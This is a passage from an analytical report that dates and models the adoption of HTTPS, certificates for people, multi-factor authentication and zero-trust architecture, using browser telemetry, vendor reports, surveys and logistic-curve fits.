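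Most of that gap comes from the way Firefox counted. Kerschbaumer and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, explain that the old series handled errors, redirects and stored pages in ways that understate HTTPS. In January 2025 they collected new data from more than 140 million users. Of all page loads, 90.4% started as HTTPS, and the browser upgraded another 1.7%. A further 5.5% went to addresses on local networks, such as the settings page of a home router, and only 2.4% went unencrypted to public sites. If local addresses are excluded, HTTPS carried about 97% of page loads. Thompson and colleagues report similar shares for public sites in Chrome, with 98% on Windows and nearly 97% on Linux.

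Countries that started late mostly caught up. In Japan, 36% of Chrome page loads on Windows used HTTPS in early 2017, and 93.8% of Firefox page loads did in January 2025. But ten of the least developed countries averaged 72.2%, and Sudan was at 51.2%.

### What the curve gets right and wrong

The Firefox figures for October 2015 and December 2017 fall on either side of the midpoint, which is where a logistic curve works best. At 37.8%, the ratio of encrypted to unencrypted page loads is 0.61. At 66% it is 1.94. The two dates are about 2.2 years apart, so

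k = ln(1.94 / 0.61) / 2.2 ≈ 0.53 a year,

and the time from 10% to 90% is 4.4 / 0.53, or a little over eight years. That is close to the rate of 0.55 for firewalls in Norwegian enterprises, though page loads and enterprises are such different units that the match may be a coincidence.

The curve passes 50% in late September 2016, only weeks before Firefox's first day above that level. It passes 90% in late 2020, at about the same time as Chrome. It fits well from 2014 to 2020.

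The logistic curve fails badly for earlier years. Extended backwards, it puts HTTPS at 10% of page loads in mid-2012, some 17 years after the first public version of SSL. For 2000 it gives about one page load in 7,000, which is almost certainly too low, since online shops and banks had been using HTTPS for years by then. Nobody seems to have measured page loads at the time, but HTTPS use probably stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. A single logistic curve cannot describe both phases, because it represents growth driven by the same force throughout.

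HTTPS took eight years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and 25 years to reach 90% counting from when a workable defence first existed, so either figure is defensible. A forecaster who applies the growth rate from the fast years to a defence that is still spreading slowly will be much too optimistic.

### Why counts of sites lag behind

HTTPS reached a given share of websites years after it reached the same share of page loads, because popular sites encrypted first and receive most of the visits. If only the busiest of ten sites encrypts, and it receives 60% of all visits, then 10% of sites use HTTPS but 60% of page loads do. On the real web, HTTPS availability declined gradually from the top 100 sites to the top million. In February 2017 Felt and colleagues found it on 70% of the top 1,000 sites, 60% of the top 10,000 and 51% of the top 100,000.

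On phones, people reach Facebook or Google Search through apps, so a larger share of browser visits go to small sites. If big sites were responsible for the high page-load figures, HTTPS use should therefore have been lower on phones. In the United States, HTTPS accounted for 57% of page loads in Chrome on Android, against 63% on Windows.

Even the way a big site is built can change the figures. When a Facebook user clicks on a friend's name, the site replaces the contents of the page without loading a new page. Counting those clicks as page loads raised Chrome's desktop figure by about 20 points.

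The best long series on site adoption counts sites that redirect visitors to HTTPS. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of site elements for websites* (2025) gives 26.9% for January 2018, 45.9% for January 2019 and 57.4% for January 2020. According to Gelbmann, sites reached 50% in April 2019, a little over two years after Firefox page loads did. Earlier figures are less certain. For the million sites, Felt and colleagues give 10% in their results but 17% in their discussion, and Threatpost quotes the security researcher Troy Hunt's figure of 18.4% for around the same time.

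A logistic curve through W3Techs' 2018 and 2020 figures for the share of websites that use HTTPS by default has a growth rate of 0.65 per year and reaches 90% in late 2022. W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element broken down by ranking* (2026) gives the actual share as only 90.1% on 18 July 2026. Adoption reached 90% more than three years later than on the curve, even though the 2018 and 2020 figures fall on either side of the midpoint.

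*Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete*, from SIDN, the registry that runs the Dutch .nl domain, reports that medium-sized sites do worst on HTTPS because they often have independent hosting and get less attention, while small sites do fairly well because large hosting companies look after them. When SIDN counted every .nl domain, including neglected ones that hardly anybody visits, only 48% had a valid certificate.

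Felt and colleagues also made forecasts in 2017 that have held up well. They expected desktop browsing to be largely HTTPS within two years, and Chrome's figures for 2019 ranged from 72% to 95%. They expected widespread adoption among less popular sites to take five more years unless something sped it up, and W3Techs reported that more than two thirds of sites redirected to HTTPS by January 2021. They had detailed data and a trend already under way, so their task was far easier than predicting in 2005 when the trend would begin.

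### Why the growth came when it did

One of several possible explanations for the change between about 2010 and 2018 is that the threat became visible. In the 2000s many sites encrypted only the login page, then sent the visitor a cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, over an unencrypted connection. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi could copy the cookie and take over the account. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that made it possible to do this in a couple of clicks. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that governments were collecting Internet traffic in bulk.

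Firesheep and Snowden's disclosures probably mattered, but they don't closely match the timing of HTTPS adoption. Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep. In 2014, the year after Snowden's disclosures, under 30% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS. Both events seem to have influenced large companies and browser makers first, and everyone else later. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* describes webmail moving first, then search and social networks, with ordinary sites following in 2015–2017.

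The price of certificates and the work of installing and maintaining them slowed adoption among small sites. Aas and colleagues report that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site. Operators also let about a fifth of certificates lapse.

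Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December 2015 with free certificates that software could request, install and renew without human help. A company named StartCom had already offered free certificates, but without full automation. Free certificates and automation depend on each other. A certificate authority can only afford to give away millions of certificates if no staff handle them, and a hosting company can only automate certificates for all its customers if they are free. An established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for the new certificates, so existing browsers accepted them immediately. DANE, a rival scheme, needed browsers to change first and was barely adopted.

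Aas, the executive director of Let's Encrypt, told Threatpost it was "no coincidence" that adoption took off in the month the service launched. Let's Encrypt certainly had a large effect on sites. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 fairly popular sites and found that the share without HTTPS fell from 44% in September 2015 to 14% in January 2019. By then about 30,000 of the sites had Let's Encrypt certificates, although some had switched from another authority.

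Let's Encrypt must have had a much smaller effect on page loads than on the growth of encryption among small sites. In September 2019, only 3.7% of new secure connections made by Firefox test users relied on a Let's Encrypt certificate. The busiest sites bought their certificates elsewhere, so the rise in encrypted page loads from 38% to 80% came mostly from large companies that could always have afforded to encrypt.

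Hosting companies' defaults also mattered for small sites. For *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, researchers signed up with eight hosting companies as ordinary customers in 2017 and 2018 and compared their offerings. Among sites outside the top 10,000, HTTPS adoption was 81% at Cloudflare, which switched it on automatically for free. It was 24% at GoDaddy, which charged for it or left it out of its cheapest plan, and 25% among sites that ran their own servers. Defaults don't explain everything, since OVH also switched HTTPS on automatically but reached only 49%, barely above the average of 45%.

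More surprisingly, good tools made no visible difference on their own. Let's Encrypt's installation tool worked with only some types of server software, but the type a site used barely predicted whether it had HTTPS. Newer sites were not much more likely to have it either, so waiting for old sites to disappear would not have solved the problem. But sites that had adopted HTTPS almost always kept it. Fewer than one in 1,000 of those whose certificates expired in late 2017 failed to renew.

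Browser makers also pressed websites to adopt encryption. From January 2017, Chrome and Firefox warned users who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. Chrome extended the warning to all text boxes that October and marked every HTTP page "Not secure" in July 2018. It also reserved some features, such as access to a visitor's location, for encrypted sites. Google's search engine had given encrypted sites a slight ranking advantage since 2014.

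So many changes happened in the same few years that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. EFF (2016) credits nearly all of them, along with faster servers. But asking individual users to protect themselves clearly achieved very little. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million people ever switched on Firefox's strict HTTPS-Only Mode, and about a third of them later switched it off.

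### Chrome asks first

By 2020 Chrome's figures had stopped rising. Thompson and colleagues argue that the few remaining unencrypted connections still mattered, because an attacker needs only one of them to send a user to a malicious page. Most Chrome users still made unencrypted connections regularly.

The "Not secure" label could not prevent this. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people often overlook the label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Some unencrypted pages also redirect to an encrypted one so quickly that the label never appears.

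In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting that tries HTTPS first and asks for permission before it opens an unencrypted site. In October 2025 Google announced that it would turn the setting on for everyone within a year. Google first turned it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion users who had chosen extra protection, and had extended it to all users by 21 October 2026. Firefox's milder version, described in Attack & Defense's *HTTPS First in Firefox 136* (2025), also tries HTTPS first but falls back to an unencrypted connection without asking.

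Google could make the strict setting the default only because so few sites still lacked HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. At 2015 levels of adoption, the browser would have interrupted people constantly, and they would have learned to click through the warnings. In this case the strict default came at the end of adoption, about six years after HTTPS had passed 90% of page loads.

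The default makes insecure connections harder to use, but users can still dismiss the warning or turn the setting off. It also covers only public sites. Many home routers share the private address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can verify who owns it.

### Two ways to count the wait

| Milestone for the web | Date | Years since recognition (1994) | Years since a workable defence (1995) |
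|---|---|---|---|
| Workable defence | 1995 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% of page loads (Firefox) | early 2017 | 23 | 22 |
| 50% of websites redirect to HTTPS | April 2019 | 25 | 24 |
| 90% of page loads (Chrome) | about 2020 | 26 | 25 |
| 90% of websites redirect to HTTPS | by July 2026 | 32 or fewer | 31 or fewer |
| Chrome asks permission by default | October 2026 | 32 | 31 |

These lags are far longer than those for firewalls, and both starting dates can be disputed. In 1994 the recognised threat was to payments and passwords. Few people thought that reading a newspaper online required encryption until Firesheep in 2010, or even Snowden's disclosures in 2013. If the need to encrypt ordinary pages is dated from 2010, encryption took about seven years to reach 50% of page loads and ten to reach 90%. If it is dated from 2013, those lags fall to about four and seven years.

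A workable defence became available at different times for different sites. A business with its own server could buy a certificate in the 1990s, at a price and with some effort. A small site on shared hosting often could not use HTTPS because, according to Aas and colleagues, many hosting companies gave customers no way to switch it on. For those sites, the defence became available in December 2015. A little over three years later, half of all websites were redirecting to HTTPS, and within eleven years 90% were.

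The dates in the table better match the definitions used for firewalls, since an ordinary company could obtain HTTPS in 1995 and it stopped the attack that people were worried about. But for much of the 22 years HTTPS took to reach 50%, most site owners saw no reason to encrypt, so the figure does not represent 22 years of effort to adopt it.

### Certificates for people and email

Certificates for people had a much weaker start. The CSI/FBI surveys that tracked firewalls also asked about "digital IDs", and *Trends in the use of authentication technologies between 1998 and 2002* (2003) collects the answers:

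| CSI/FBI survey of | Respondents using digital IDs |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 20% |
| 1999 | 34% |
| 2000 | 36% |
| 2001 | 42% |
| 2002 | 38% |
| 2003 | 49% |

By comparison, 81% of respondents already had a firewall in 1998. As with the firewall series, the figure for any single year could be off by about ten percentage points. "Digital ID" is also a loose term, and an organisation could have answered yes even if only a handful of its staff had certificates.

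A logistic curve through the first and last figures has a growth rate of about 0.27, half that of HTTPS page loads, and reaches 90% in 2011. There is little evidence that adoption reached 90% by then. Comparable figures for later years are hard to find for either staff certificates or S/MIME, and encrypted email remains unusual outside governments and a few regulated industries.

The difference is mostly in who has to act. One operator can install one certificate and protect every visitor to a site. With staff certificates, each employee needs a private key, and must be able to use it on several devices and replace it when it expires or a laptop goes missing. Organisations that can insist on this have managed it. The US Department of Defense, for example, issues its staff with smart cards that hold certificates. Passkeys, which give each user a key pair without a certificate, are a later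 attempt to remove the same burden.

Email is even harder, because a sender can encrypt a message only if the recipient already has a certificate. The price of certificates can't be the main obstacle, since software can check who controls an email address about as easily as it can check who controls a domain.

Certificates for people are therefore a censored case. By 2003, 25 years after Kohnfelder's thesis, their adoption had not clearly reached 50% even among large organisations, and the record doesn't show whether or when it did.

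## Dating the adoption of multi-factor authentication

Certificates for people spread slowly because every user had to look after a private key. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is easier for users, who usually only have to type a short code or tap a phone, and this is probably why it has spread further than staff certificates. But each person still has to enrol and take an extra step at login, and MFA is far from universal four decades after the first products went on sale.

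### Codes, approvals and keys

The login-software company Okta distinguishes three kinds of factor in *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2023* (2023): something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). MFA requires at least two different kinds. A password plus a security question shouldn't count, because the user knows both, although Okta lists security questions among its MFA methods.

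One-time codes are the oldest common method. A small device or phone app holds a secret number, and the server has a copy. About every 30 seconds, both use the secret and the current time to calculate the same six-digit code. A user who types the matching code almost certainly has the device, since an attacker who knows only the password has a one in a million chance of guessing the code on each try. A server can also generate a random code and send it by text message, which is easier for users but lets in anyone who persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card.

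With a push approval, the server sends a request to an app and the user taps to accept it. People sometimes accept requests they did not start. In September 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems by sending a contractor one request after another until the contractor accepted one.

Codes and approvals both fail against a fake login page that relays everything to the real site. When the victim types a password into the fake page, the attacker's server immediately enters it on the real one. The real site asks for a code, so the fake page asks for it too. Once the victim enters the code, the server relays it and the attacker is logged in as the victim.

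A passkey or a hardware security key prevents this. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) explains that the private key held on the user's device works only on the site or app the user created it for. The browser checks the site's address, so a lookalike page gets no usable signature even if it fools the victim.

| Second factor | Stops a guessed or reused password? | Stops a fake page that relays the login? | Main remaining weakness |
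|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | yes | no | theft of the phone number |
| Code from a device or app | yes | no | users type codes into fake pages |
| Push approval | yes, unless the user accepts by mistake | no | repeated requests |
| Security key or passkey | yes | yes | theft of the session after login |

Even the weaker MFA methods stop most attacks. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. Microsoft sells MFA, but the figure is plausible because most of these attacks are crude. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), more than 97% of them are password guessing, in which attackers often try a few common passwords on many accounts.

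Virtualization Review reports that the few attackers who get past MFA are about ten times as likely to use malware to steal the token that keeps a user logged in as they are to use fake pages. A passkey can't prevent that theft, because it happens after the login.

### Four possible starting dates

In 1979 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs published a study of 3,289 passwords that people had chosen. They found that 86% were very short or appeared in a dictionary or list of names, so an attacker with a computer could guess them. This meets the definition of recognition because they described a general problem rather than a single break-in. But few people had passwords then, and few outsiders could reach the computers that used them.

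Hardware tokens went on sale in the mid-1980s. The best known, SecurID from the American company Security Dynamics, displayed a code that changed every minute or so. A company could buy tokens for its staff and stop password guessing almost completely. Organisations therefore had a workable but expensive defence from about 1985.

Mass phishing followed in the early 2000s, when criminals posing as banks and online shops sent huge numbers of emails. Until then, a careful user could stay fairly safe by choosing a strong password, but a strong password didn't protect users who were tricked into handing it over.

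In October 2005, American bank regulators said in joint guidance that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk online banking, and expected banks to have something better by the end of 2006. Many banks added security questions, which met the guidance but were not a second factor.

The first two dates fit the definitions used for firewalls and HTTPS, but the later ones better describe when ordinary organisations had a strong reason to act. Even 2005 is early to say that consumers had a workable defence, because hardly any websites offered one. Google made free codes available to all its account holders in 2011.

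### From 35% to 70% of Okta's users

The best series on MFA comes from Okta, which counts logins by the employees and contractors of its corporate customers. The later figures are from *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (Okta, 2024) and *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025).

| Month | Okta workforce users who signed in with MFA |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 35% |
| March 2020 | 50% |
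| January 2023 | 64% |
| January 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 70% |

These are records of what people did, so they are more reliable than answers to a questionnaire. But all of Okta's customers have already paid for a system that can provide MFA, so adoption among companies in general is almost certainly lower.

The definition is also generous, because it counts anyone who logs in with MFA once in a month, even if every other login needed only a password. However, Okta misses people who use another company's MFA before they reach its system, which makes its figure too low, though it expects this effect to be slight.

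The 2025 figure isn't strictly comparable with those for 2023 and 2024, because Okta stopped counting customers in regulated environments and recalculated earlier years. This made a large difference in some industries. Okta first reported the January 2024 figure for arts and entertainment as 53%, then a year later as 63%.

### Other populations

Adoption elsewhere ranges from nearly everyone to hardly anyone:

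| Population | Share with MFA | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Large UK businesses | 90% | late 2025 |
| Users at Okta's Indian customers | 89.4% | January 2025 |
| Users at all Okta's customers | 70% | January 2025 |
| Microsoft Entra ID users | almost half | 2025 |
| All UK businesses | 47% | late 2025 |
| UK charities | 38% | late 2025 |
| Google accounts | under 10% | January 2018 |
| Twitter accounts | 2.6% | second half of 2021 |

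The British official survey is the best guide to ordinary organisations, because it samples businesses in general rather than one vendor's customers. It first asked about two-factor authentication in the 2022 edition, when 37% of businesses and 31% of charities required it, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Research Insights*. The UK government figure for businesses was 40% in 2024/2025 and 47% a year later. Micro businesses accounted for much of that rise, going from 35% to 43%. Some controls in the survey were only recovering from a dip the year before, so the seven-point rise may overstate the trend.

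Large organisations lead in the British survey but come last in Okta's data. Okta's *Use of multi-factor authentication (MFA) nearly doubles since 2020* (2023) reports that in January 2023, 79% of users at organisations with fewer than 300 employees signed in with MFA, compared with 54% at those with more than 20,000. The most likely explanation is that Okta counts individual users, while the British survey counts a whole company as using MFA even if it does so for only one application. Okta's small customers are also unusual, since most small firms never buy a separate login system.

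Microsoft's figures fall between the two. Practical 365's *Slowly But Surely Entra ID Multifactor Authentication is Protecting User Accounts* reports that 38% of monthly users of Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, had MFA in February 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* gives a figure of 41% of enterprise customers later that year. *Synced passkeys and high assurance account recovery* (Patel, 2025) put the share of users at almost half by December 2025. Microsoft doesn't appear to have used the same unit each time, but the upward trend is clear enough.

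Most consumers did not adopt multi-factor authentication when it was optional. A Google engineer told a security conference in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used two-step verification, seven years after Google had offered it to everybody. Twitter's transparency reports show that 2.3% of active accounts used two-factor authentication in the second half of 2020 and 2.6% a year later. At that pace, Twitter would have needed more than a century to reach 50%.

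### Extrapolating past a jump

The 2023 and 2025 figures from Okta give a simple forecast. At 64%, the ratio of users with MFA to users without it is 1.78, and at 70% it is 2.33. The logistic growth rate is therefore

k = ln(2.33 / 1.78) / 2 ≈ 0.136,

or about 0.14 a year. Going from 70% to 90% would take ln(9 / 2.33) / 0.136, or about ten years, which puts 90% around the beginning of 2035. This growth rate is only a quarter of the one for HTTPS page loads or for firewalls in Norwegian enterprises.

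Extended backwards, the curve gives 54% adoption for February 2020, when the true figure was 35%. It also can't reproduce the rise that followed, of 15 percentage points in about a month. Okta's customers had been adding about five points a year before the pandemic, so that rise would have taken them three years at their earlier rate.

MFA adoption rose in 2020 because companies had sent their staff home and people were logging in from outside the office network, not because attackers had suddenly improved or MFA had suddenly become cheaper. Okta's customers already had a login system that supported MFA, so they could turn it on quickly once they had a pressing reason. For these companies, at least, a lack of technology did not cause the long delay before 2020.

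As with HTTPS, no single logistic curve fits such a change of pace. Fitting the curve only to later years avoids the jump but leaves very little data. The rise from 64% to 66% during 2023 would put 90% adoption in 2041, while the rise from 66% to 70% during 2024 would put it in 2032, and part of the difference may come from Okta's change of method. The averages also hide smaller jumps. Liu reports that adoption rose in a single year from 62% to 81% in Hong Kong and from 63% to 80% in South Korea.

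The same calculation gives a later date for UK businesses. Fieldwork for the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2022* (2022) ran from October 2021 to January 2022, almost four years before the fieldwork for the latest edition. Adoption rose from 37% to 47% over that time, or about 0.11 a year in log-odds. At that rate, it would pass 50% around the end of 2026 and reach 90% in about 2047. No one should take a forecast that far ahead literally, but it shows how much the date depends on the population chosen.

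| Counting from | Years to 50% of Okta's users (2020) | Years to 50% of UK businesses (not by late 2025) | Years to 90% of Okta's users (if in 2035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of password guessing, 1979 | 41 | more than 46 | 56 |
| Hardware tokens on sale, about 1985 | 35 | more than 40 | 50 |
| Mass phishing, about 2003 | 17 | more than 22 | 32 |
| US bank guidance, 2005 | 15 | more than 20 | 30 |

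Moving the starting date changes the lag by up to 26 years, far more than any error in Okta's figures could. Even the shortest lag to 50%, 15 years, is nearly twice the eight years that Norwegian enterprises took to reach 50% after a workable firewall appeared. That lag would have been longer without the pandemic, since at five percentage points a year Okta's users would have reached 50% in early 2023.

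### When providers stopped asking

Google changed its approach in October 2021, when it announced that it would switch on two-step verification for 150 million more people by the end of the year, starting with accounts that already had a suitable backup such as a recovery phone. It also required two million YouTube creators to turn it on. In February 2022 Google reported that it had done both, and that the number of compromised accounts among these users had halved.

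Google's 50% fall in compromised accounts is much smaller than Microsoft's 99%, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's figure covers all attacks, most of which are weak guesses that would have failed anyway, while Google's covers only accounts that attackers took over, including those taken by more skilful methods.

Okta's customers provide an unusually clean comparison between encouraging MFA and requiring it. Their administrators manage the login system, so they know why MFA matters. With encouragement, adoption among these administrators rose from 90% in January 2023 to 91% a year later. In August 2024 Okta began to require MFA for its administration console, and by that autumn it had enforced the rule for 62% of customers. Liu reports that adoption among customers' administrators had reached 100% by August 2025, about a year after the requirement began.

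Microsoft also began with administrators. In August 2024 it announced that it would make MFA mandatory for its Azure cloud service. The requirement reached the main administration websites in October 2024 (Cyber Magazine, 2026). A second phase, from October 2025, extended it to people who manage Azure through other tools, such as the command line (Microsoft, *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*). Administrators are a small part of Entra ID's users, so these rules can explain only a little of the rise from 38% to almost half. A broader measure was already under way in February 2024, when Microsoft was adding ready-made MFA policies to the accounts of customers with certain paid licences (Practical 365).

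After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require MFA before they would sell cyber cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a manufacturer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had overstated its use of MFA and protected only its firewall with it. The company agreed to give up the policy.

But insurers can influence only the firms that buy from them. In the latest British survey, 10% of businesses had a specific cyber policy and another 37% had some cyber cover within a wider policy. A further 22% did not know whether they were insured, so presumably no insurer had pressed them about MFA.

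Regulators have gone further with payments than with staff logins. European rules have required two factors for most online payments and bank logins since 2019, although national authorities gave online shops more time. In 2021, the US government ordered its agencies to adopt MFA, and New York's financial regulator required it for anyone using a regulated firm's systems from November 2025.

Regulated industries were nevertheless behind in Okta's 2023 data. MFA use was 60% in financial services, 56% in healthcare and 48% in government, compared with 75% in professional services. The government figure understates use because it leaves out staff who log in with smart cards through another system. Okta blames the lag on old applications that accept only a username and password, so a rule requiring MFA takes effect slowly where those applications are still in use.

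### Passkeys, a second adoption inside the first

Bruce Schneier warned in 2005 that attackers would get around one-time codes by relaying them through fake sites. Phishers were doing this to Citibank customers by 2006. Practitioners therefore knew about the main weakness of codes 15 years before half of Okta's users had any MFA.

A workable defence took longer. Security keys based on an open standard went on sale in 2014, but each user had to buy one and carry it. Passkeys that sync between a person's devices arrived in 2022, the same year that Okta released FastPass, its own phishing-resistant method. The wait was nine or 17 years, depending on which of these counts as workable.

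Less than 4% of Okta's workforce users had a phishing-resistant authentication method in January 2023. Under the revised counting method, the share was 8.6% in January 2024 and 14.0% in January 2025. If phishable codes are considered inadequate, MFA adoption among Okta's users is therefore 14%, not 70%.

A logistic curve through the last two figures has a growth rate of 0.55 a year and puts adoption of phishing-resistant methods at 90% in 2032. That cannot happen if MFA as a whole doesn't reach 90% until 2035, because everyone with a phishing-resistant method also has MFA. The two curves cross in 2031, at about 85%. Either passkey adoption will slow down, or passkeys will speed up MFA adoption as a whole by bringing in people who have never used a second factor.

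The second possibility is plausible because passkeys are easier to use than the methods they replace. Patel reports that Microsoft's consumer users succeed in 95% of passkey sign-ins, compared with 30% with older methods. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of passkeys if the people who set one up are more comfortable with computers, but the 65-point gap is large enough to allow for that.

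Employers that require multi-factor authentication (MFA) can get it adopted very quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users* says that 92% of Microsoft's own staff accounts used this kind of MFA as of April 2025, less than 18 months after the company began a large security programme. In November 2025, Microsoft put coverage at 99.6% of its users and devices. Few companies have as much control over the software they use, or as strong a reason to show that it works.

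Other organisations mostly kept these methods for administrators and other high-risk users, according to Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026). In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that from 1 September it would enable passkeys for everyone in Entra ID who used text or voice codes, and prompt them to register one at their next MFA login. People new to MFA had to set up a different method before they could add a passkey. Microsoft (2026) said in a separate notice that it would remove that requirement from November.

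Consumer figures for 2026 are large but hard to convert into an adoption share. Microsoft cites an estimate of five billion passkeys in use worldwide from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard. One person can have a dozen passkeys, and most people who have one can still log in to the same account with a password, so an attacker will target the password instead. Criminals can also get in through account recovery by posing as a user who has lost a phone. Microsoft plans to stop accepting security questions for password resets in January 2027.

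On 1 February 2027, Microsoft will stop sending text and voice codes for Entra ID. Users who still depend on them for MFA will then have to register a passkey before they can sign in, and their employers will not be able to opt out of the prompts. Organisations that need text or voice codes will still be able to buy them from a phone company.

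## Dating the adoption of zero trust

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes it harder to log in as somebody else, but it does little to limit what a user can do after logging in. On a traditional office network, a dishonest employee or an attacker with a stolen login token can often reach far more than one person's job requires. Zero trust limits this access by checking each request, wherever it comes from, against the user's identity, the device's state and a written policy.

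Zero trust is the youngest of the four defences and the hardest to date. It is an architecture, a way of arranging many products and rules, and organisations move to it piece by piece, whereas they can buy a firewall or install a certificate on a particular day.

### One request, two designs

Suppose an employee in a hotel wants to open the personnel database from a company laptop.

Under a perimeter design, the laptop connects to the office over an encrypted link and the firewall lets it in. The database may require a password, but the network will now carry the laptop's traffic to many other servers. If the laptop has malware, the attacker can search for a poorly protected machine and continue from there, which is known as lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this design to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then mix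 freely in the departure area.

Their document, NIST Special Publication 800-207, moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. In the version best suited to company-owned laptops, the same request goes like this:

1. Software on the laptop catches the request and sends it to a policy administrator, the component that opens and closes connections.
2. The policy administrator passes the request to a policy engine, which makes the decision. The engine takes into account who is asking, what that person's role allows, whether the laptop has its security updates, and signs of trouble such as unusual behaviour or a new type of attack.
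3. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The laptop software and the gateway together form the policy enforcement point, which blocks any connection that the administrator has not approved.
4. The channel closes when the employee finishes, or earlier if something goes wrong, such as a failed request to log in again.

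This approval covers only the personnel database, so opening the payroll system requires a new request and decision. Malware on the laptop might still steal personnel records during the approved session, but it would have much more trouble reaching other systems.

The policy engine can only assess people and machines it has on record. Rose and colleagues warn that incomplete records will usually cause it to refuse legitimate requests. An organisation therefore has to list its users, devices, applications and data flows before it can switch on the checks, and few large organisations have a complete list.

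### From a pressure group to a federal deadline

Security chiefs at several large companies began discussing the weakness of perimeters in the summer of 2003. They founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004, according to Howells's *World without frontiers*, and called the problem "deperimeterisation". One pressure in those years was that firewalls were becoming harder to maintain as traffic grew in volume and variety, according to Spencer and Pizio's *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (2023). The members also had a commercial motive. They wanted open standards that would let information flow securely between organisations, as TaoSecurity's *The Jericho Forum* noted in 2005.

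The Jericho Forum (2007) wrote in its list of commandments that protection should fit the particular asset at risk, and that the change would come within its readers' "corporate lifetime". The group declared its job done in October 2013. Dobson and Hietala (2013), of the standards body that hosted it, explained that the whole industry now understood and quoted the idea. They could fairly say that the idea was widely recognised, but most organisations had barely started to act on it.

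The name "zero trust" dates from 2010. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, attacked the old ideal of a network with a hard shell and a soft centre. The report's main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to American credit bureaus. Cummings sold credit reports to a criminal gang, and a firewall was no help because he had access to valid client passwords. The thefts went on for about two years after he left the job and affected some 30,000 people.

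Kindervag proposed that organisations should secure all access regardless of location, give users only the access they need, and inspect and log all traffic. That November, Kindervag, Balaouras and Coit's follow-up, *Build Security Into Your Network’s DNA* (2010), covered the design of such a network.

Google then showed that a very large company could work this way. After a break-in by hackers, which it disclosed in January 2010, Google began moving its staff applications off the privileged internal network, in a project named BeyondCorp. The first BeyondCorp paper, published in December 2014, described employees working from any network without a special link to the office, because each application checked the user and the device. But Google had built the system for itself with its own engineers, so, like DEC's firewalls of the 1980s, it doesn't count as a defence that an ordinary organisation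 could obtain.

The internet company Cloudflare began selling a similar access service in January 2018, and Google offered one to remote workers at other companies in April 2020. NIST published its definition of zero trust that August. Even then, Rose and colleagues listed gaps that held buyers back, including a lack of common terms for planning and purchasing and of standard interfaces between components.

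The best date for zero trust becoming a workable defence is therefore 2020, although 2018 is also reasonable. The evidence that zero trust works is thinner than for the other three defences. Firewalls clearly kept out worms like Blaster, and Microsoft can count the attacks that MFA blocks, but there is no comparable figure for how much lateral movement zero trust prevents.

The US government soon required its own agencies to adopt zero trust. In December 2020 investigators found that attackers had entered several federal agencies through an update to network software from SolarWinds, a supplier the agencies trusted. Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021, required agencies to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-09, which set goals for agencies to meet by the end of fiscal 2024 (30 September 2024). The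 goals included giving staff phishing-resistant MFA and encrypting web traffic inside agency networks. Each agency also had to make at least one internal application safely available over the public internet, which is a good practical test of whether it can do without its perimeter.

These goals fell well short of full zero trust. In its draft of the *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, OMB called the plan a starting point and referred agencies elsewhere for guidance on a mature architecture. The Defense Department published its own strategy in November 2022 and set a target for the end of fiscal 2027.

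### How far the agencies got

The fullest recent evidence is *Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit of 22 civilian agencies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Its results are as of August 2026, almost two years after OMB's deadline. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) gives more detail.

| What GAO looked for | Agencies, out of 22 |
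|---|---|
| A fully developed plan | 20 |
| A record of how mature zero trust is on all high-value and high-impact systems | 13 |
| All the selected federal guidance addressed | 5 |

If having a plan counts as adoption, 91% of the agencies had adopted zero trust, which would put them past the 90% milestone. By the strictest of GAO's measures, 23% had adopted it.

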